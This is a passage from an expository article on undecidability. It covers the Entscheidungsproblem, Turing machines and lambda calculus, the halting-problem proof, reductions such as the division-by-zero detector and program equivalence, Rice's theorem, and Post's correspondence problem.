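# Undecidability and automated decisions: which problems no algorithm can settle, and what follows for systems that decide by themselves

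## Decision problems, algorithms and the meaning of "decidable"

In the theory of computation, a decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to every member of an infinite set of inputs. One example is "Is n a prime number?", where the inputs are the whole numbers. Another is "Does program P ever stop when it runs on input x?", where the inputs are pairs of programs and data. A single input, such as n = 91, is an instance of the problem. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer on every instance, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that undecidable problems exist, and researchers have since found them in planning, control engineering, computer security and the checking of programs. No automatic procedure for an undecidable problem can be guaranteed to decide every case correctly.

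### Hilbert and Ackermann's question

The subject grew out of logic. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. They called this the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". First-order logic is the formal language of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", together with letters that stand for properties and relations. A statement in it is valid if it is true whatever the letters mean and whatever objects it is about.

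The sentence "if there is someone whom everybody loves, then everybody loves someone" is valid, which means it stays true whatever relation replaces loving and whatever objects replace people. The converse, "if everybody loves someone, then there is someone whom everybody loves", is not valid. It is false when the objects are the whole numbers and "loves" means "is smaller than", because every number is smaller than some number, but there is no number that they are all smaller than.

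A mathematician who fails to prove a statement learns little about whether it is provable, since there may be a proof that nobody has found. A decision method would remove that uncertainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* documents the high hopes people had for one. Heinrich Behmann, a logician in Hilbert's circle at Göttingen, compared it in 1921 to the philosophers' stone and imagined delegating proofs to "mathematical laborers". The method would also have shown whether arithmetic was free of contradiction, since one could test whether a statement and its negation were both provable. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy expected no such method and was glad of it, because with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

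By the mid-1930s logicians had decision methods for several fragments of first-order logic. One covered statements that mention only properties ("x is red") and no relations ("x loves y"). In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists for the full language.

### Turing machines

Proving that no method exists requires a definition that covers every possible method, whereas proving that one exists only requires producing it. In 1928 mathematicians had only an informal idea of a method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, and finish in a finite number of steps.

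Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the idea exact by asking what a human clerk, then called a "computer", does when calculating by rote. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. The number of different symbols must be finite, because an infinite set would include some too alike to tell apart. Turing limited the number of the clerk's "states of mind" for a similar reason. The current state and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next. Any long operation can be broken into small ones that change a single symbol or shift the clerk's attention a short distance.

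A Turing machine has these features and nothing else. It consists of an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of states and a finite table of rules. Each rule has the same form: in this state, on this symbol, write that symbol, move one square left or right, and go into that state. In symbols, if Q is the set of states and Σ the set of tape symbols, the table is a function

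δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

where the modern version adds a special state, "halt", in which the machine stops.

Here is a complete machine with two working states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1. It comes from the mathematician Pascal Michel's *Historical survey of Busy Beavers*, which is on the website of bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies small Turing machines.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
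|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape (all 0s). The trace below shows the only four squares the head visits, with the scanned square in bold.

| After step | Tape | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 **0** 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 0 1 **0** | B |
| 2 | 0 0 **1** 1 | A |
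| 3 | 0 **0** 1 1 | B |
| 4 | **0** 1 1 1 | A |
| 5 | 1 **1** 1 1 | B |
| 6 | 1 1 **1** 1 | halt |

At step 6 the machine reads a 1 in state B for the first time, and the rule for that case stops it. Other two-state machines never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through one that alternately writes 0 and 1, moving right after each, and so goes on writing 0101… forever.

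Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reads the coded rules of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. This allows one program to take another as its input, so "does program P stop?" can be posed as a problem for a machine to solve.

### Lambda calculus and the Church-Turing thesis

Church published his answer to Hilbert and Ackermann a few months before Turing, using a definition that does not resemble a machine. His lambda calculus is a notation with two basic operations: applying a function to an argument and forming functions by abstraction (*The Lambda Calculus*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Numbers are also functions in this notation. *Notes to The Lambda Calculus* (Alama, 2013) defines the number 2 as the function that takes f and x and returns f(f(x)); the number 3 returns f(f(f(x))). To calculate, one substitutes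 expressions into one another until the answer appears.

The lambda calculus has no tape or states, but Turing showed in an appendix to his paper that it defines the same functions as his machines. A machine can carry out the substitutions that evaluate a lambda expression, and a lambda expression can compute a machine's successive configurations. Later definitions based on quite different ideas have all turned out to give the same class of functions.

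According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything that a fixed mechanical method can. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "Turing machine" has an exact mathematical definition, while "fixed mechanical method" is an everyday notion that predates the mathematics. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis was bound to be an appeal to intuition, and in 1954 he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

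That explanation is not quite right, because the reverse claim also mentions the everyday notion and yet can be proved. As the logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out, a person with pencil and paper can follow any Turing machine's table, so whatever the machine computes, a mechanical method computes. The narrower obstacle to proving the thesis is showing with mathematical certainty that Turing's list of what a rote worker can do is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reviews the attempts. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of the thesis from four axioms about step-by-step computation, but a sceptic can doubt that every mechanical method obeys those axioms. Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a computation is a kind of deduction, which would bring it under known theorems of logic. His argument assumes that first-order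 logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument, which is also unproved.

The agreement between definitions is impressive evidence for the thesis, but several definitions could share the same mistake, and a plausible candidate had failed before. In the 1920s the primitive recursive functions might have seemed to include everything computable, until Ackermann described a computable function that is not primitive recursive. The analysis of the clerk is stronger evidence, because Turing argues directly from what calculating by rote involves. Serious doubts about the thesis are rare.

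An undecidability theorem is about Turing machines, and proving it does not require the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is needed only to conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem. It covers rote methods, not every imaginable physical device. Nobody has built a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before, but such a machine would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first, and could determine whether any given Turing machine halts.

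### Decidable, semidecidable, undecidable

A problem is decidable if there is an algorithm that halts on every instance with the correct answer. Primality is decidable because an algorithm can divide any integer n > 1 by every number from 2 up to n − 1 and check whether any division leaves no remainder. This is slow for large n, but it always halts and gives the correct answer.

A problem is semidecidable if an algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no". Whether program P halts on input x is semidecidable, because an algorithm can run P on x and answer "yes" if it halts. If P is still running after a million steps, it may halt later or never. Validity in first-order logic is also semidecidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid statement has a proof from a fixed set of rules, and Turing described a machine that goes through all possible proofs one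 after another, so it eventually reaches a proof of any valid statement.

If one algorithm can confirm every "yes" instance of a problem and another can confirm every "no" instance, the problem is decidable, because we can alternate between their steps until one of them stops with the answer. So for a problem that is semidecidable but undecidable, every algorithm that gives only correct answers must fail to answer some "no" instances.

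A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. The term applies to the whole problem, never to a single instance. For any single instance, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Any finite set of instances also has a correct algorithm, since a program can look up the answers in a table. Turing remarked that it might well be possible to work out as many answers to an undecidable problem as anyone asked for, "but not by a uniform process", and that after enough answers, finding more would take an essentially new method.

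### Why undecidable problems must exist

A counting argument shows that such problems exist without identifying one. It begins with the algorithms, written as Turing machines. Turing wrote each part of a machine's rule in letters and then replaced each symbol with a digit, so that the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes "DADDCRDAA;" and then 3133253117. Joining the rules together turns a whole machine into one long number. One can therefore list all the machines by going through the whole numbers in order and keeping those that encode a machine.

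Decision problems about whole numbers, by contrast, cannot all be listed. Each corresponds to the set of numbers for which the answer is "yes"; for primality, the set is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Suppose there were a list of all such sets, S₁, S₂, S₃, …. We can define a set D so that each number n belongs to D exactly when it does not belong to Sₙ. Then D differs from S₁ in whether it contains 1, from S₂ in whether it contains 2, and so on, so D is not on the list. The same argument works for any list, so no list contains every set. Georg Cantor devised this argument, which logicians call diagonalisation.

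Algorithms can be listed, and each decides at most one of these problems, so the decidable problems can be listed too. The full collection of problems is too large to list, so some of them are undecidable. In fact, almost all of them are, because removing the decidable problems leaves a collection that is still too large to list.

The counting argument is correct but less worrying than it sounds. Any statement of a problem is a finite text, and finite texts can be listed, just as algorithms can. Most of the sets without an algorithm are therefore ones that nobody could describe. Counting alone leaves open the possibility that every question an engineer would ever write down is decidable, and it took a proof about one particular problem to rule that out.

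### Undecidable, independent, intractable

People often use "undecidable" for two other kinds of difficulty. One is that an algorithm exists but takes too long to be of use, and such problems are usually called intractable. An example is checking whether a formula built from letters with "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology, meaning that it is true whichever of its letters are true. A truth table can always determine this by trying every combination, so the problem is decidable. But ten letters need 1,024 rows, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A faster computer or a better algorithm may help with an intractable problem, as cleverer methods often do with formulas like these, but neither helps with an undecidable one.

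Confusingly, many logicians also use "undecidable" for a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. Such a statement is called independent of those axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory. Independence is a property of a single statement and depends on the axioms chosen. If the statement is added as an axiom, it has a one-line proof. Turing warned that his result was "quite different" from Gödel's theorem about unprovable statements, although the two are closely connected.

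If a checking tool runs for an hour on a program without returning an answer, that is not evidence of undecidability. The tool may be slow or its axioms too weak, and another method may still settle the question for that program in a second.

### Decisions in the everyday sense

In ordinary usage a decision is a choice among actions, such as whether to close a valve or install an update, whereas a decision problem in mathematics is a question whose correct answer is already fixed. A rule for acting connects the two when its condition is a yes-or-no question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding, for any digital source, whether to trust it, and notes that somebody must first define "trust" in computational terms. Whether the question is decidable depends on that definition. If it means that a file carries a valid signature from a key on a given list, a program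 can check it every time. If it means that nothing from the source will ever send the user's files elsewhere, the question is about the behaviour of arbitrary programs and is undecidable.

An installer with that second condition can still act. It could refuse every program, or accept any program that has run for a day in isolation without misbehaving. Both rules are algorithms that always finish. But no algorithm can accept every harmless program and refuse all the others, so the designer must choose whether the installer will sometimes refuse harmless programs or sometimes accept harmful ones.

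## Why no algorithm decides whether every program halts

The halting problem is to determine, for any program P and any input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. An algorithm for it would be very useful. For example, Christian Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of a few lines can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not such a sum. It halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true, so an algorithm for the halting problem would settle the conjecture from the text of that program. This is a reason to doubt that the algorithm exists, but the proof that it does not uses a different and much shorter argument.

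### A program that does the opposite

Suppose that somebody has written a function halts(P, x) that is always right. It takes the text of any program P and any input x, and it always finishes. It returns True if P halts on x and False if P runs forever. How it works does not matter. We can then write this program:

```
def contrary(P):
    if halts(P, P):
        while True: pass     # loop forever
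    else:
        return               # stop at once
```

The call halts(P, P) checks whether P would halt if given its own text as input. Such an input is valid. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source file.

Let C be the complete text of contrary, including the code of halts, and run contrary on C. If halts(C, C) returns True, contrary goes into the endless loop, so True was wrong. If halts(C, C) returns False, contrary stops at once, so False was wrong too. We assumed that halts always returns one of the two and is always right, so no such function can exist.

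Many people find this proof unconvincing, according to a University of Illinois course text, perhaps because contrary looks like a trick. But apart from the call to halts, contrary contains only a test, a loop and a return, so anyone who could write halts could also write contrary. The argument also works without assuming that halts exists. If somebody offers a real program H as a halting checker, we can build C from it in the same way. Run on its own code, C either halts or runs forever, and H fails to report which. If H answers on the input (C, C), the answer is wrong, for the reasons above. If H never answers, C waits for it forever, so the correct answer was "runs forever" and H failed to give it.

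### The same proof as a table

We can list all programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each row of the table below shows what one program does when given the text of P₁, P₂, P₃ or P₄ as input. The entries are invented for illustration.

| | on P₁ | on P₂ | on P₃ | on P₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **halts** | runs forever | halts | halts |
| P₂ | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever | halts |
| P₃ | halts | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever |
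| P₄ | runs forever | halts | halts | **halts** |
| contrary | runs forever | halts | halts | runs forever |

The bold diagonal shows what each program does on its own text, and contrary does the opposite of the diagonal entry in each column. So contrary's row differs from the row of P₁ in the first column, from the row of P₂ in the second, and so on. The list contains every program, so contrary is not a program.

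This proof adds a computability requirement to Cantor's diagonal argument. Cantor only needed his set D to exist, not a way to work out its members, but this proof needs a program that computes the reversed diagonal. A correct `halts` would make that program possible, and the program would need a row of its own.

### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this theorem, its proof or the word "halt", although textbooks usually credit the paper with both the theorem and the proof. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, quote eleven examples of this attribution, one of them from an earlier book by Hamkins.

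Turing was interested in machines that print the digits of numbers such as π, and such a machine must never stop. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many binary digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. The word "circular" is misleading, because a circular machine need not repeat itself. Hamkins and Nenu describe a machine that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). If there are only finitely many pairs, the machine is circular, even though it keeps searching through larger and larger numbers.

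Turing first proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free, meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. Suppose that one could. We could then build a machine M that goes through the coded descriptions of all machines in order and picks out the circle-free ones. M prints the first digit of the first circle-free machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Each of these machines prints infinitely many digits, so M can always find the one it needs. M is therefore circle-free too, and it must come up in its own search, say in the kth place. M then has to print the kth digit of its own output, which it can find only by simulating itself until that digit appears. The simulation reaches the same point and has to start another simulation, so the kth digit never appears. This contradicts the conclusion that M is circle-free.

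Turing knew that reversing the digits would give a shorter proof. He called it "perfectly sound" but feared that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

Turing's second theorem, on what is now called the printing problem, is closer to the halting problem. It shows that no machine can determine, for every machine M, whether M ever prints the symbol 0. Suppose that a machine E could. Let M₁ be a copy of M that prints some other mark in place of the first 0, let M₂ do the same for the first two 0s, and so on. Let G be a machine that applies E to M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, and prints 0 if and only if it finds one that never prints 0. If M prints infinitely many 0s, G never finds one. If M prints only finitely many, G does. Applying E to G therefore reveals whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, so E could be used to determine whether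 M is circle-free, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

We can easily convert the printing problem and the halting problem into each other. We can alter any machine so that it halts if and only if the original prints 0. In the other direction, we can make any machine print a special symbol just before it halts. The circle-free problem is harder than both, because it would remain undecidable even for a machine that could look up the answer to any halting question.

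Scholars disagree about how much credit Turing deserves for the halting theorem. His 1936 paper proved that no algorithm decides whether a machine ever prints 0. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, thinks it incorrect to credit him with the halting theorem, because a machine can print 0 without ever halting, or halt without printing 0. Hamkins and Nenu accept the statement that Turing "essentially proved" it. The disagreement is not about the mathematics, since Lucas also proves that a method for solving either problem would solve the other. Converting one problem into the other takes so little work that "essentially proved" seems fair, although the 1936 paper does not state the halting theorem.

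### Who named the halting problem

The logician Stephen Kleene published the theorem in recognisable form, with a self-referential proof, in *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). He wrote of machines that eventually "stop"; the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis, who thought he had probably first used it in lectures that year. Hamkins and Nenu give Davis's 1958 book *Computability and Unsolvability* as its first appearance in print, but Lucas found it in a duplicated text from 1957 by Hartley Rogers, who had seen Davis's manuscript. Rogers wrongly attributed the term to Turing.

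Turing did know the result for ordinary programs. In 1965, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalled that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, and said he had promptly forgotten the details.

Davis's version of the problem fixes one machine and varies only what is on its tape at the start. This is no easier if the machine is universal, because its tape can hold the code of any other machine. So even for this one machine, no algorithm can determine, for every starting tape, whether it will halt.

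### Church's answer to Hilbert

Church reached a similar theorem through the lambda calculus, which works by substitution. When no further substitution is possible, the expression is in normal form and the calculation ends. Some expressions never reach normal form. For example, the function (λx. x x) applies its argument to itself, so each substitution in (λx. x x)(λx. x x) gives back the same expression.

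In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proved that no algorithm determines, for every expression, whether it has a normal form. His argument is also diagonal. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a list of all the expressions that have a normal form. An algorithm can produce this list by trying substitutions on every expression and collecting those that finish. Define E(n) as m + 1 if applying Aₙ to the number n gives a number m, and as 1 otherwise.

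Computing E requires knowing when the calculation will never finish, which the supposed algorithm would determine. Some expression with a normal form would then compute E, and it would be on the list, say as Aₖ. But E is defined so that E(k) differs from the result of applying Aₖ to k, so the algorithm cannot exist. Church did not find the theorem surprising. He showed that the problem is equivalent to telling which expressions can be turned into which others, and pointed out that a method for doing this would have settled most of the familiar open questions of elementary number theory.

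Hilbert and Ackermann's question was about first-order logic, so answering it took a further step, which Church (1936) supplied in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*. He added to first-order logic a finite number of axioms describing the arithmetic needed to keep track of substitutions. In this larger system, the statement "expression X can be turned into expression Y" is provable exactly when it is true. Because the axioms are finite in number, they can be joined into one statement T. A statement Q then follows from the axioms exactly when first-order logic alone proves "if T, then Q". A decision method for first-order logic would therefore solve the problem about lambda expressions, which no algorithm can solve, so no such method exists.

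Church's note is about which statements are provable, while Hilbert and Ackermann had asked which are valid. Gödel's completeness theorem makes these the same question.

### A machine's run as a logical formula

*On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) translates each machine directly into a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints 0 at some point. *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic* (Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, 2012) starts from halting instead, which is a little simpler.

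Take the two-state machine that halted after six steps in the earlier example. To describe its run we need a few relations:

- F(x, y) means that y comes immediately after x, whether x and y are moments or squares of the tape.
- K_A(t) means that the machine is in state A at moment t, and K_B(t) and K_halt(t) do the same for the other states.
- I(t, y) means that the machine is scanning square y at moment t.
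- S₀(t, y) and S₁(t, y) mean that square y contains 0 or 1 at moment t.

One of the machine's rules was "in state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right, go to B". As a formula, for all t, t′, y and y′, it becomes

K_A(t) ∧ I(t, y) ∧ S₀(t, y) ∧ F(t, t′) ∧ F(y, y′) → K_B(t′) ∧ I(t′, y′) ∧ S₁(t′, y)

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". A further clause says that every other square keeps its symbol. Let RULES be the formulas for all the rules joined together. Let START say that at some moment the machine is in state A, scanning a square, with 0 on every square. Let ORDER say that every moment has a next one, that every square has a neighbour on each side, and that neither sequence ever circles back on itself. The whole formula is

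START ∧ ORDER ∧ RULES → there is a t such that K_halt(t)

Suppose first that the machine halts. We can then prove the formula by following the run. START gives the first configuration, one application of a rule gives the second, and for this machine the sixth application gives K_halt. Since the formula is provable, it is valid.

Now suppose the formula is valid. It is then true whatever its letters mean, including when they have the meanings listed above and describe the machine's actual run. START, ORDER and RULES are all true of that run, so the machine must eventually reach the halt state.

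The formula is therefore valid exactly when the machine halts, and a program can write it out from any machine's table. A method that could decide validity could also decide halting, so Hilbert and Ackermann's question has no positive answer. Turing's own proof had errors of detail, as Church noted in his *Review of On computable numbers with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Restricting the formulas does not always make the problem decidable. Church showed that it stays undecidable for formulas that begin with three "there is" phrases, followed by any number of "for every" phrases, and contain no other such phrases.

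### What can still be settled

Running a program still confirms that it halts, if it does. A checker can also recognise some programs that do not. If a machine ever returns to exactly the same state, head position and tape contents, it will repeat the same steps forever. Norton, in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, gives a two-line machine that steps right and left on a blank tape, and a checker that keeps a record of past configurations would catch it after two steps. The hard cases, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, are programs that run forever without repeating themselves. (A program with a fixed amount of memory cannot do this, so the theorem depends on unlimited memory.)

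A short argument may be enough to show that a machine never halts, even if it never repeats a configuration. The earlier machine that writes 0101… is an example, since its rules plainly never lead to a halt. Turing similarly remarked of his own problem that one can often show that whole classes of machines are circle-free.

No one can prove that it is impossible to settle whether a particular program halts. Suppose there were such a proof for a program P. If P halted, running it would eventually settle the question, so the proof would imply that P runs forever. But that would settle the question, which contradicts the proof. Church used this argument for expressions without a normal form.

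Every algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many instances, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers to those instances would make it correct on every instance, which is impossible.

In practice, according to the University of Illinois text, existing tools can determine halting for most of the programs people give them, but for some they have to answer "I can't tell".

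### Why patching never finishes the job

We could try to repair the checker each time it fails. Let H₀ be a checker that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none, and let C₀ be the version of contrary built from H₀. When C₀ is run on its own text, it waits forever for an answer from H₀, which never gives one because any answer would be wrong. So we can add a line to H₀ that returns "runs forever" for this case, and call the improved checker H₁.

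But H₁ is a different program from H₀, so C₁, the version of contrary built from H₁, has a different text. The new line does not apply to C₁, and H₁ never returns an answer for it. Adding a line for C₁ produces H₂, which fails on C₂, and so on.

Automating the repairs still leaves a program that H gets wrong. Each C is built from the one before by a fixed recipe, so a new program H* could recognise every member of the series C₀, C₁, C₂, … and return "runs forever" for all of them, which corrects infinitely many failures at once. But H* is itself one finite program, and it fails on the version of contrary built from H*. If we broadened its pattern to include that version, H* would return "runs forever" and the program would immediately stop, making the answer wrong.

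The argument applies to any checker, however it works. After the logician Paul Bernays raised an objection, Church revised part of his own argument to show this for the lambda calculus. Given any algorithm that lists only expressions without a normal form, he could construct another such expression that the list leaves out.

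## How to show that another problem is undecidable

Most undecidability proofs since Turing and Church show that an algorithm for the new problem would also solve a problem already proved undecidable, so they need no new diagonal argument. They do this with a reduction, an algorithm that translates each instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. If halting reduces to a problem X, then an algorithm for X would let us answer any halting question by translating it into a question about X. No algorithm decides halting, so no algorithm decides X.

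A proof of this kind has four steps:

1. State the new problem exactly, including its infinite set of instances.
2. Choose a problem with a known proof of undecidability, such as halting.
3. Give an algorithm that turns every instance of the old problem into an instance of the new one. It must always finish, so it cannot run a program and wait to see whether it halts.
4. Check that the answers agree in both directions. A "yes" in the old problem must produce a "yes" in the new one, and a "yes" in the new one must come only from a "yes" in the old.

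### A perfect detector of division by zero

Many programmers would like a tool that reports, for any program P and input x, whether P ever divides by zero when run on x. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, show that a perfect tool could be used to decide halting. An instance of either problem is a program paired with an input. For simplicity, assume that dividing by zero gives 0 and the program then continues.

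The translation makes two changes to the text of P. It replaces every division a / b with a call to a function div(a, b), which returns 0 when b is 0 and divides normally otherwise. It then inserts the instruction 1 / 0 just before every point where the program can stop. Here is a small program P and its translation Q:

```
def P(x):
    while x != 1:
        x = x - 2
    return 10 / x

def Q(x):
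    while x != 1:
        x = x - 2
    result = div(10, x)
    1 / 0
    return result
```

On input 7, P counts down through 5 and 3 to 1 and stops, and Q then divides by zero. On input 8, P skips over 1 and runs forever, so Q never reaches the division.

For the general proof, suppose that P halts on x. Q follows the same steps as P, because div gives the same results as the divisions it replaced. So Q reaches the instruction inserted just before an exit and divides by zero. Now suppose that Q divides by zero on x. The divisions originally in P cannot be the cause, because Q performs them with div, which never divides by zero. Q must therefore have reached one of the inserted instructions, which appear only just before exits, so P halts on x.

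The second half of the proof depends on replacing the old divisions. Otherwise, the detector would output "yes" for a program that divides by zero on its first line and then loops forever, even though it never halts.

With a perfect detector we could write the following function, which cannot exist:

```
def halts(P, x):
    Q = translate(P)
    return divides_by_zero(Q, x)
```

The same method works for other run-time errors, such as writing outside an array's bounds. We first remove every way the original program could cause the error, then cause it deliberately at each exit.

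Engineers rarely know the input in advance, so they usually want to know whether any input makes a program divide by zero. This is undecidable too. Given P and x, we can write a program that ignores its own input and runs P on x. This new program divides by zero on some input exactly when P divides by zero on x.

### Program equivalence is harder than halting

Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, they either return the same output or both run forever. An equivalence checker could confirm that an optimised program still does what the original did. Bagnara and colleagues show that such a checker could also be used to decide whether a program P halts on every input. The checker would compare a version of P that returns 1 at every exit with a program whose only instruction is "return 1". The two are equivalent exactly when P halts on every input.

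Whether a program halts on every input is undecidable, again because we can write a program that ignores its input and runs P on x. This problem is also harder than ordinary halting. Suppose programs could consult an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question of the form "does program P halt on input x?". No program can do this itself, but one that could consult the oracle would decide ordinary halting at once and still be unable to decide whether a given program halts on every input.

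Bagnara and colleagues' explanation is that a program typically has infinitely many inputs. The intuition is right but not quite a proof, because a single halting question can cover infinitely many cases. For example, one question to the oracle would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is about every even number greater than 2.

A proof can start from programs that are allowed to consult the oracle, which we can call oracle programs. No oracle program decides halting for all oracle programs, because the argument with contrary still works if every program in it may consult the oracle. We now translate this problem into the one about all inputs. Given an oracle program M and an input x, we write an ordinary program Q that treats its own input n as a proposed record of a complete run of M on x, including the oracle's answers. Q checks the record as follows:

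- If some step does not follow from M's instructions, Q halts.
- If the record contains the answer "halts", it must also give the number of steps. Q runs the program in question for that many steps, and halts if the program has not stopped by then.
- If the record contains the answer "runs forever", Q runs the program in question, alongside any others with the same answer, and halts if one of them stops.
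- If Q never finds a mistake, it runs forever.

If M halts on x, there is a correct record of its run, and Q runs forever on that record. If M never halts on x, every proposed record contains a mistake, so Q halts on every input. An oracle program that could decide whether Q halts on all inputs could therefore decide whether M halts on x, which is impossible. (The answers come out reversed, but a program can easily swap "yes" and "no".)

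As a result, although halting is at least semidecidable, no algorithm can confirm every case in which two programs are equivalent, or every case in which they are not. If such an algorithm existed, we could use the halting oracle to check whether it ever halts on a given pair of programs, and that would decide equivalence.

Rule 2.2 of MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules for critical software, runs into this difficulty. It bans any operation whose removal would leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Proving that a program complies would require showing that removing any combination of operations changes its behaviour, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the program's size. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that compliance is generally impossible to prove, whether by a tool or by human review.

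### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that a large class of questions about programs is undecidable, without a separate reduction for each. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved it for properties of the set of numbers that a program lists. In its usual modern form, the theorem states that every semantic, non-trivial property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, which is its output on each input or the fact that it gives none. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

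To prove it, let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose for now that LOOP lacks the property. Some program has the property, so choose one and call it GOOD. Given any P and x, we can write:

```
def Q(y):
    P(x)               # run P on x and ignore the result
    return GOOD(y)
```

If P halts on x, Q computes what GOOD computes, so Q has the property. If P runs forever on x, Q never gets past its first line and computes what LOOP computes, so Q lacks the property. An algorithm that decides whether a program has the property would therefore decide halting. If LOOP has the property, we replace GOOD with a program that lacks it, and the same argument works with the answers reversed.

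Both conditions are needed. The text of Q differs from the texts of GOOD and LOOP, so we can draw conclusions about Q only if the property depends on what programs compute. If every program had the property, or none did, we could not choose the second program.

| Property of a program | Does Rice's theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| It returns 0 on input 0 | Yes |
| It halts on every input | Yes |
| It sorts every list of numbers correctly | Yes |
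| It contains exactly three if-statements | No, because this is about its text |
| It runs for more than 1,000 steps on input 0 | No, because this is about its speed, not its output |
| Some Turing machine computes the same function | No, because every program has this property |

The last three properties are decidable. We can count the if-statements, run the program for 1,001 steps, or always answer "yes". But a property can fail Rice's conditions and still be undecidable, as division by zero does. Two programs can return the same outputs even though only one divides by zero, so the property is not semantic in the strict sense, and we needed a separate reduction to prove it undecidable.

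Bagnara and colleagues use "semantic" more broadly, for properties that depend on the contents of memory during a run or on which parts of the program it reaches. They write that all non-trivial properties of this kind are undecidable, but some are decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program reaches line 5 within its first thousand steps on input 0 by running it for a thousand steps. Their rule of thumb for coding rules is safer, because it says a rule is decidable if it depends only on what is known before the program runs, such as variable names and types, and "almost certainly" undecidable if it depends on values known only at run time. In the edition of MISRA C that they studied, 37 of the 158 rules that concern only the code and the compiler are undecidable.

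Rice showed that non-trivial questions about a program's complete set of outputs are undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, let R be a program that takes a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and returns 7 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. R halts on every input, and 7 is among its outputs exactly when P halts on x. The theorem rules out only a general method, and Rice added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions".

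### Post's correspondence problem

Halting is an awkward starting point when the new problem has nothing to do with programs. In 1946 the logician Emil Post published an undecidable problem about strings of letters, which is often easier to translate. An instance is a finite set of tiles, each with one string on top and another below. The problem is to determine whether we can lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom strings read the same. We may use each tile as often as we like, but must use at least one. Take these three tiles:

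| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 10 | 011 |
| Bottom | 101 | 00 | 11 |

The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution:

| | Tile 1 | Tile 3 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 011 | 10 | 011 |
| Bottom | 101 | 11 | 00 | 11 |

Both rows read 101110011. Without tile 1 there is no solution, because the top and bottom of each remaining tile begin with different digits, so the two rows would differ at the first digit. For any set of tiles, a program can try all sequences in order of length, and it will find a solution if there is one. But no algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists.

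Tiles can imitate a Turing machine. We write each stage of its run as a string, with the state just before the scanned square, so 00A00 means that the machine is in state A and scanning the third of four blank squares. One rule of the earlier two-state machine, "in state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right, go to B", becomes a tile with A0 on top and 1B below. Other tiles copy a symbol by having it on both top and bottom. A starting tile has # on top and #00A00# below. To match the bottom row, we have to lay tiles whose tops spell 00A00#, and their bottoms then spell the next stage, 001B0#. The bottom row therefore stays one stage ahead. Further tiles add blank squares when the machine needs them, and let the top row catch up once the machine halts.

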